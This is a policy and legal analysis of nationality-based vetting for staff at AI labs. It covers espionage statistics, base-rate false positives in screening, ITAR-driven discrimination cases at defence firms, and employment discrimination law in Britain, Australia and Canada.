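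Alex Nowrasteh of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, included foreigners and commercial espionage in a 2021 study. He identified 1,485 people who had spied on American soil between 1990 and 2019, of whom 890 were foreign-born, 583 were native-born and 12 were of unknown origin. The foreign-born made up 60 per cent of the spies, while immigrants were less than 14 per cent of the population throughout the period. That gap is too large for defenders of open recruitment to dismiss. Some of it arises because "foreign-born" includes visitors and people whom a government sent to spy, and their cases are little evidence of the risk posed by an engineer who has worked in the United States for ten years.

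Some of it may also reflect where investigators look. Andrew Kim, a lawyer, studied prosecutions under the Economic Espionage Act between 1997 and 2015, inferring defendants' ethnicity from their names. He found that 21 per cent of defendants with Chinese names were never proved guilty of espionage or another serious crime, compared with 11 per cent of those with Western names. If prosecutors bring weaker cases against one group, they are probably also watching it more closely, and will find more of its real offenders. Statistics on caught spies cannot separate that effect from a true difference in behaviour.

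Figures on whether spies were recruited before or after vetting are harder to find. Herbig reports that about two-thirds of the spies who began after 1990 had volunteered, and people usually volunteer once they have something to offer. Aldrich Ames had worked for the CIA for more than twenty years when he approached the Soviet Union in 1985. Jeffrey Delisle, a Canadian-born naval intelligence officer with Top Secret clearance, walked into the Russian embassy in Ottawa in 2007. One exception is Ana Montes, an American who was already working for Cuba when she joined the US Defense Intelligence Agency in 1985. She passed its vetting and spied for 16 years.

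No comparable dataset for Britain, Australia or Canada appears to be public. There also seems to be no good evidence on how long foreign-born offenders had lived in the country where they offended. Longer residence gives vetting officers more to check, but it is unknown whether someone who has lived in a country for ten years is less likely to betray an employer than someone who has lived there for three.

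### False positives in a large workforce

Even a real difference between groups can be a poor basis for judging individuals when the offence is rare. Suppose that 10,000 people work on sensitive systems at AI labs and that five of them will steal secrets over the next ten years. The labs use a screen that flags 80 per cent of future thieves and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else. These figures are invented, and the screen is probably more accurate than any real one.

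| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future thieves | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Everyone else | 500 | 9,495 | 9,995 |
| Total | 504 | 9,496 | 10,000 |

The screen catches four of the five thieves, but fewer than one in a hundred of the people it flags is a thief. This is because the base rate, or how common the offence is before any screening, is so low. A small error rate among the 9,995 honest people produces far more flags than the four correct ones.

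Suppose the lab barred non-citizens instead of using the screen, and that non-citizens made up 3,000 of the 10,000 staff and three of the five thieves. One in 1,000 non-citizens would be a thief, compared with one in 3,500 citizens, so a non-citizen would be 3.5 times as likely to steal. The bar would still exclude 2,997 honest people to stop three thieves, and would leave the other two in place.

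The labs lose 1,000 employees for each theft the bar prevents. If losing one costs $500,000 in recruitment and delayed work, the bar is worth it only if the average theft would do more than $500 million of damage. That figure isn't absurd for the weights of a frontier model, which a hostile state could use for years, but it would be for most of a lab's other files. The calculation also assumes that a foreign intelligence service that could no longer use non-citizens would not approach citizens instead.

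False positives matter less if a flag leads only to a closer look. At $20,000 per review, the labs could examine all 504 flagged people for about $10 million, or $2.5 million for each of the four thieves among them. But the reviewers would then have to identify those four. AGSVA's denial rate of 0.04 per cent would mean four refusals among 10,000 applicants, but there is no reason to think the people refused would be the thieves.

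### Proposals after the arrest

Officials treated the arrest as a national security matter from the first day. In the Justice Department's announcement, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, promised to protect American intellectual property "from foreign threats", although the complaint does not allege spying. Some groups have since called for the federal government to vet the labs' foreign staff.

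They have a reasonable case, since a company's own vetting is weaker than a state's. If the prosecutors' account of the messages is right, a foreign royal spent many months trying to recruit an OpenAI engineer, and there is no public sign that OpenAI knew. A government agency might have known, or could at least have questioned the engineer, who would have faced legal consequences for lying.

The proposal's weakness is that it covers only foreigners. Alfozan's lawyer told the court that he was "weeks away" from US citizenship. If he had waited until the new year, he might have done whatever he is accused of as an American, and no scheme for foreign staff would have covered him. Vetting everyone with access to the most sensitive systems would avoid this problem, and Khawam and Schnabel's proposal for graded checks is closer to that approach. But vetting everyone would also mean more cases for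 agencies that have struggled with the ones they already had.

Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI has raised a different possibility, faster citizenship. This would have a large practical effect for labs in Australia and Canada, where most long-settled foreign staff lack the citizenship they need for the higher clearances. Engineers who can settle permanently also have less reason to listen to recruiters from their home country. But faster citizenship would not test a person's foreign ties, and in Alfozan's case it would only have removed the one formal barrier sooner. The idea makes more sense if the government vets applicants at the same time and finishes both decisions together.

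Supporters of outright nationality limits can point out that foreigners are over-represented among known spies and that passports are quick and cheap to check. They can also fairly argue that the government should protect technology this important without waiting for a theft to be proved in court. But Khawam and Schnabel warn that a bar would drive researchers abroad. Prosecutors say a member of the Saudi royal family had been offering Alfozan a job in AI for months. If an American lab had to dismiss an engineer because of his nationality, he could accept such an offer openly and take everything he remembered with him.

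## Defence firms that sorted staff by nationality, and discrimination law

If a lab copies clearance rules when no government contract requires them, it is choosing to select staff by nationality or residence, and discrimination law applies to that choice. Defence firms in Canada and Australia have faced a similar problem for more than twenty years. US arms-export rules required them to keep some employees away from American technology, while local law forbade them to treat those employees differently.

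### How ITAR classifies employees

The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) control American military equipment and technical data, even after they leave the United States. Under 22 C.F.R. § 120.51, a firm abroad that shows such data to a foreign person is treated as sending it to every country where that person has ever held citizenship or now holds permanent residence. Holland & Knight (2022) described a State Department proposal to stop counting former citizenships. The department had not made a companion change to its staff-screening rule by June 2026, so it has probably not adopted the proposal.

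The State Department once looked at birthplace as well. Since 2011, foreign firms have been able to rely instead on host-government clearances or on screening for "substantive contacts", the test that Khawam and Schnabel would borrow for AI labs. The current rule limits this option to unclassified data and requires firms that screen their staff to have non-disclosure agreements too (eCFR, *Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers to employees*). Anyone with such contacts in China or certain other countries is presumed to be a risk.

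Under a newer provision, British or Australian citizens who hold a second nationality can receive classified material without a further licence if they work for an approved firm and have a clearance equivalent to SECRET or above. Employee C, who is British and Iranian, could benefit from this in London. The provision does not include Canada.

ITAR does not cover ordinary commercial AI models. A lab is most likely to encounter it when adapting a model for a weapons system. However, an order like the one Commerce sent Anthropic in June 2026 could create the same conflict in a London or Toronto office.

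### Bell Helicopter and General Motors

In the best-documented Canadian case, Bell Helicopter excluded a student named Darguste from a two-week internship at its factory near Montreal because he was born in Haiti. Darguste was born in 1967, came to Canada a few months later and became a citizen in 1979. He held no other citizenship and had served in the Canadian armed forces. In 2006 Bell chose him and 14 others from 34 students, but on the first day it told him he could not take part. Bendaoud (2013), in *Quand la sécurité nationale américaine fait fléchir le principe de la non-discrimination*, reports that Bell had agreed to withhold certain data from employees born in countries on an ITAR list.

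Quebec's human rights commission concluded after an investigation that Bell had discriminated. The parties then settled on confidential terms, according to the commission's *Application des normes ITAR* (2008), so no tribunal ruled on the complaint. The commission accepted that defence manufacturers need security measures but insisted that they apply those measures regardless of origin. The listed countries included China and Iran, so Bell's rule would also have excluded Employee C, despite C's Canadian citizenship.

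Quebec's Charter of human rights prohibits excluding people from jobs and training because of their ethnic or national origin, unless the exclusion is based on qualities the job requires. The employer must show that its rule is connected to the work and that accommodating the person would cause undue hardship. Bendaoud argues that Bell would have failed this test, because it could have applied for American permission or offered Darguste a placement away from the protected technology. He also argues that the threat of penalties and lost contracts would not have counted as undue hardship. This second argument is less certain, because although Canadian courts have refused to let employers use their customers' prejudices as a defence, a foreign government's penalties put more pressure on an employer. In 2004 General Motors and General Dynamics agreed to pay $20 million over 248 alleged ITAR violations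 in Canada, Australia and Europe.

General Motors' defence business in Ontario sent employees home on full pay in 2002 because they held citizenships other than Canadian or American. In 2007 it settled complaints from six unionised employees, and the affected staff returned with restricted access or moved to other jobs. One of the six, Elie Faysal, a Canadian and Lebanese citizen, got a temporary American authorisation and worked from January 2009 until it expired that March. He was still on paid leave in June 2011.

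The Supreme Court of Canada has decided a related case but did not settle the main question. Bombardier refused to train Javed Latif, a Canadian pilot born in Pakistan, because US authorities had denied him security approval. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Quebec Human Rights Tribunal orders large damage award against Bombardier [Canada]* reports that a tribunal awarded him more than $300,000 in 2010. He lost on appeal, and the Supreme Court upheld that result in 2015 because nobody had proved that his origin was a factor in the American decision. The court also warned that companies cannot blindly follow a discriminatory foreign decision. Bell's rule explicitly named birthplaces, so a complainant in Darguste's position would not have had Latif's difficulty proving that origin was a factor.

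### The Australian exemptions

Australian defence firms usually ask for permission before they sort staff by nationality. State and territory laws let a tribunal or commission exempt an employer from parts of discrimination law for a fixed period. Boeing obtained a three-year exemption in Victoria in December 2003 and a renewal in May 2007. It made aircraft parts near Melbourne under American licences that barred most foreign and dual nationals from the technical data.

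*The Exemption Approach Toward Rights*, by Bowal and Brierton, describes how a Victorian tribunal renewed Boeing's exemption from discrimination law. The tribunal member weighed equality against jobs, defence capability and research funding, and thought there was a real threat that Boeing's operations would close. A union urged him to refuse the renewal to put pressure on the US government, but he doubted that a Victorian tribunal's ruling would make it back down. Boeing had dismissed nobody under the first exemption and had moved five workers to other programmes. The renewal required Boeing to use the exemption only where necessary, consider seeking American approval for individuals, explain the effects to staff in plain English and report every six months.

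BAE Systems received a narrower exemption from the same tribunal in 2008. The Human Rights Law Centre's *VCAT Considers Exemption under Equal Opportunity Act* reports that BAE wanted to allocate defence work by nationality and show nationality on security passes. The tribunal allowed colour-coded passes but not passes that stated a person's nationality, which it considered "a matter of idle curiosity" to everyone except security staff. It also refused to let BAE dismiss people under the exemption, because BAE could comply with the security rules without dismissing anyone.

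In the Australian Capital Territory, the discrimination commissioner refused BAE an exemption in 2010, but the two sides agreed on terms after mediation. The latest exemption, the ACT Human Rights Commission's *Discrimination (BAE Systems Entities) Exemption 2026* (2026), dates from 17 July 2026 and lasts three years. It lets BAE ask about nationality for jobs that involve ITAR material and take the answer into account. If the American contract does not cover an employee's nationality, BAE must ask the State Department to add it. When BAE moves someone to other work, it must explain why and take all reasonable steps to limit the harm. It must also tell staff how to apply for Australian citizenship.

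The Queensland Industrial Relations Commission (2025) granted Saab, a Swedish-owned defence company, a five-year exemption from discrimination law. More than 700 of Saab's 1,071 workers in Australia needed approval to use ITAR technology. Saab said that approval for a named individual could take nine to 15 months and might never come. The Commission considered whether the exemption was necessary, whether a non-discriminatory method would work, and whether the exemption served the community.

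Bowal and Brierton found more than 30 other applications and extensions prompted by American export rules. Tribunals eventually granted all but one, which they dismissed because the firm already had a defence. Bowal and Brierton favour the system but criticise the thin evidence behind the decisions, because tribunals mostly assumed the economic benefits. Firms still use the system, and Linfox's *Important Notice* (2025) announced another application in Victoria.

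A lab could not easily rely on the defence firms' record to defend its own policy. The firms pointed to contracts and laws under which they could be penalised, whereas a lab would be asking a tribunal to excuse a restriction it had chosen itself.

### The law in each country

The table lists the laws most likely to apply to a lab.

| Law | Does it cover citizenship? | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
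| Britain: Equality Act 2010 | Yes, as part of race | National security; occupational requirements; government-approved arrangements |
| Australia: Racial Discrimination Act 1975 | No, but it covers national origin | No general security exception |
| Victoria, Queensland and ACT acts | Yes, as part of race | Exemptions granted in advance; some job requirements |
| Canadian Human Rights Act | Not by name, but it covers national origin | Genuine job requirements |
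| Ontario Human Rights Code | Yes, by name | Citizenship requirements imposed or authorised by law |
| Quebec Charter | Not by name, but it covers national origin | Qualities the job requires |

In Britain, an employer who rejects someone for being Chinese commits direct discrimination, which is lawful only under a specific exception, even if the policy was generally reasonable. Section 192 of the Equality Act permits proportionate action to safeguard national security. The section is not limited to public bodies, so a lab could try to use it, but no reported decision appears to settle whether a company may rely on its own assessment of the threat.

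A separate exception, in Schedule 23, allows discrimination by nationality or length of residence under arrangements that a minister has made or approved. A lab would therefore have firmer legal protection with a minister's approval than if it relied on its own view of national security.

Australia's federal Racial Discrimination Act covers national origin but not citizenship, so the state and territory discrimination acts matter more here. Another federal law, the Defence Trade Controls Act, gives employers a reason to sort staff by nationality. Since September 2024 it has made it an offence to supply controlled military or dual-use technology to a "foreign person" within Australia without a permit, unless an exception applies. The maximum penalty includes ten years in prison. Permanent residents such as Employee B are not foreign persons under that act.

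The Canadian Human Rights Act applies to the federal government and to industries such as banking and telecommunications. Most private labs would come under provincial law, which varies. In *Imperial Oil v Haseeb* (2023), Ontario's Court of Appeal restored a finding that the company had discriminated by citizenship when it required a graduate engineer to be eligible to work in Canada permanently. Imperial Oil's rule admitted permanent residents as well as citizens, so a lab that hired only citizens would have a weaker case.

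### Hiring, reassignment and questions

Refusing to hire someone is the hardest decision to defend, because the person loses the whole job even if only part of it is sensitive. Refusal is easier to justify if all the work is classified and the lab has no other work to offer. An employer may reject someone who has no right to work in the country, which is separate from citizenship.

Moving an employee to uncleared work does less harm but can still be discrimination. If the sensitive project leads to promotion or a bonus, the employee loses those too. A lab elsewhere could reasonably follow the Australian conditions by first seeking permission for the individual, then explaining the move and protecting the person's pay and prospects where possible.

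The law on what employers may ask varies more. British employers may ask about nationality or past addresses, but a rejected applicant can use the question as evidence of discrimination. Queensland prohibits requests for information on which an employer might unlawfully discriminate, which is why Saab's exemption covered its questions as well as its decisions. Ontario and Quebec also restrict asking applicants questions that touch on protected grounds. A residence history can reveal where someone comes from, though it is not itself a protected ground. The safest course is to ask everyone who needs a clearance the same questions, after the job offer, and to keep the answers away from hiring managers.

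### When a residency requirement discriminates

Indirect discrimination occurs when an employer applies the same rule to everyone, the rule disadvantages a protected group, and the employer cannot justify it. Suppose a London lab requires five years of UK residence, and 95 per cent of British applicants qualify but only 40 per cent of foreign applicants do. The lab would have to justify the rule even though it never mentioned nationality.

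The House of Lords considered a similar rule in *Orphanos v Queen Mary College* (1985), where a college charged higher fees to students who had not lived in the European Community for three years. The court rejected the college's justification and held that the rule indirectly discriminated against a Cypriot student, but he recovered no money. The college had no security reason for its rule, so the case does not settle whether a lab could justify such a rule on security grounds.

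A British employer must show that its rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Protecting model weights would surely qualify, but the lab would also have to explain why it needed five years of residence rather than two, and why it could not check records from abroad. Australia's test of a checkable background undermines the case for a fixed number of years, because it shows that a government can protect secrets while accepting people whose years in California are well documented. A private company has less access to foreign records than a government does, but it should at least accept the records it can get.

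Under Australian state law, the test is whether the requirement is reasonable. Under Canadian law, it is whether the employer could accommodate the person without undue hardship. A lab would be in a stronger position under either test if it allowed exceptions and applied the requirement only to the few people who handle raw weights.

Employee D, the British citizen back from California, could also challenge a five-year rule. Since 2024 the Equality Act has let people outside the disadvantaged group claim if the rule puts them at substantively the same disadvantage. Employee B could not challenge the five-year rule, because B has lived in the country for seven years and meets it, but a ten-year rule would exclude B.

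### Employee B

The table compares a contract that requires clearance with a lab's own ban on Chinese citizens in sensitive roles.

| Country | Government contract requires clearance | Lab's own ban |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Sponsor B for SC; move B to other work if officials refuse | Direct discrimination unless an exception applies |
| Australia | Keep B off classified work; check whether an exemption is necessary | Probably unlawful under state law without an exemption |
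| Canada | Sponsor B for Secret; wait for citizenship before Top Secret | Unlawful in Ontario unless an exception applies; less certain in some provinces |

In Britain, Chinese citizenship does not formally bar B from SC, so a lab that refused to put B forward would be stricter than the government and could hardly claim that the contract required it to refuse. The ban would also be difficult to defend as proportionate, because the government is willing to assess Chinese citizens individually for access to SECRET material. If the lab put B forward and officials refused the clearance, the lab could take B off the contract for lack of clearance, which is a safer reason than nationality.

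An Australian lab cannot obtain even a Baseline clearance for B without a waiver, so it has a good reason to keep B off classified work, but no obvious reason to dismiss B or keep B off commercial models. If B became an Australian citizen and the lab still excluded B for having been born in China, B could also complain of national-origin discrimination under federal law.

In Canada, B can apply for Secret clearance, and a lab should let officials decide whether B's years in China can be verified. It is less clear whether a lab can lawfully require citizenship for Top Secret work. Ontario law allows citizenship requirements that are "imposed or authorized by law", but the Top Secret rule comes from a Treasury Board directive and applies to a private firm through its contract. The rule probably falls within that exception, though no reported decision appears to confirm this. No Canadian court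 appears to have decided whether the threat of American penalties justifies excluding someone by nationality, because Bell and General Motors both settled.

In all three countries, graded vetting like the system Khawam and Schnabel propose would be easier to defend than a ban. Questions about foreign ties would still affect B more than most colleagues, so the lab would have to justify asking them, but B would have a chance to answer.
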